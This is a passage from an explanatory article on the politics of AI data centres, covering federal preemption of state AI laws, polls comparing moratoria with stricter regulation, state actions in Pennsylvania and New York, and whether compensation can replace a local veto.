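The Economist's gradual approach competes with three more forceful ones. The first, favoured by some politicians, is to limit what states and towns can do through federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and requesting a draft federal law to replace many of them. The draft was supposed to leave state rules on data-centre infrastructure alone, apart from general permitting reforms. Such a law would threaten safety rules like California's, but a county could still refuse to rezone land for a data centre.

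A stronger law could take that power away too, and some states have already limited the reasons a local government can give for refusing. Such a law would get more data centres built without making them more popular. Saline's residents kept fighting after the settlement undid their township's refusal. The University of Virginia researchers also linked opposition to distrust of the federal government, developers and large technology companies, so a federal override would come from an institution that many opponents already distrust.

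Stricter regulation of data centres is much more popular than a moratorium. In a July Morning Consult poll of 2,202 registered voters, 57% preferred clear rules on transparency, community input and bills, while 23% preferred a moratorium on all new data centres, according to *Data Center National Polling* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants more regulation of AI. Pennsylvania has taken the regulatory approach through an executive order from Governor Shapiro, which sets requirements on energy costs, transparency and the environment and gives municipalities more say over development, according to Axios.

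Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternative. Another Morning Consult poll asked whether the country should stop building data centres to reduce demand for electricity or continue building them. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reports that 45% chose to stop and 38% to continue. When the alternative was clear rules, only about half as many voters chose a halt. The questions also differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that many people support a halt because they see no other way to get protection.

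Politicians may still find imposing a halt easier than writing rules. Governor Hochul of New York had signalled opposition to a broad moratorium and called data centres a "local decision for municipalities", Heatmap reported, but she later signed the first statewide halt.

### Compensation or a veto?

A serious objection to most of these remedies is that residents who oppose a data centre want the power to refuse it, which compensation doesn't give them. Heatmap Pro's poll supports this, since a majority of voters said they wouldn't accept any payment. So does the reaction in Hazle, where people treated $10,000 as an insult. When residents vote on data centres directly, they nearly always restrict or ban them.

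The objection is right about a large minority, and perhaps about most people when the offer is cash. It is less convincing when the offer changes the project. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the share who would keep a data centre out fell to 38% when safety rules were attached. In ARI's poll, fewer than a quarter wanted a complete halt when they could have rules instead. A resident may refuse money for herself because taking it would feel like selling out her neighbours, but still want a noise limit that protects everyone.

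These are answers to hypothetical questions. In a real dispute, the people who would never accept the project are the most likely to attend the hearing, so a developer could lose the vote despite having majority support in the county. Nobody has yet properly tested these remedies, for example by comparing towns where developers offered binding terms before the first hearing with similar towns where they did not.

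A veto can also make compensation possible. Google wrote its 14 pages of commitments in Indianapolis while waiting for a vote it might lose. A town that can't refuse has little to bargain with, and its residents have no reason to believe a developer's promises. Leaving the final decision with local people may therefore make some of them more willing to accept a data centre, but it also lets the remaining opponents block it.
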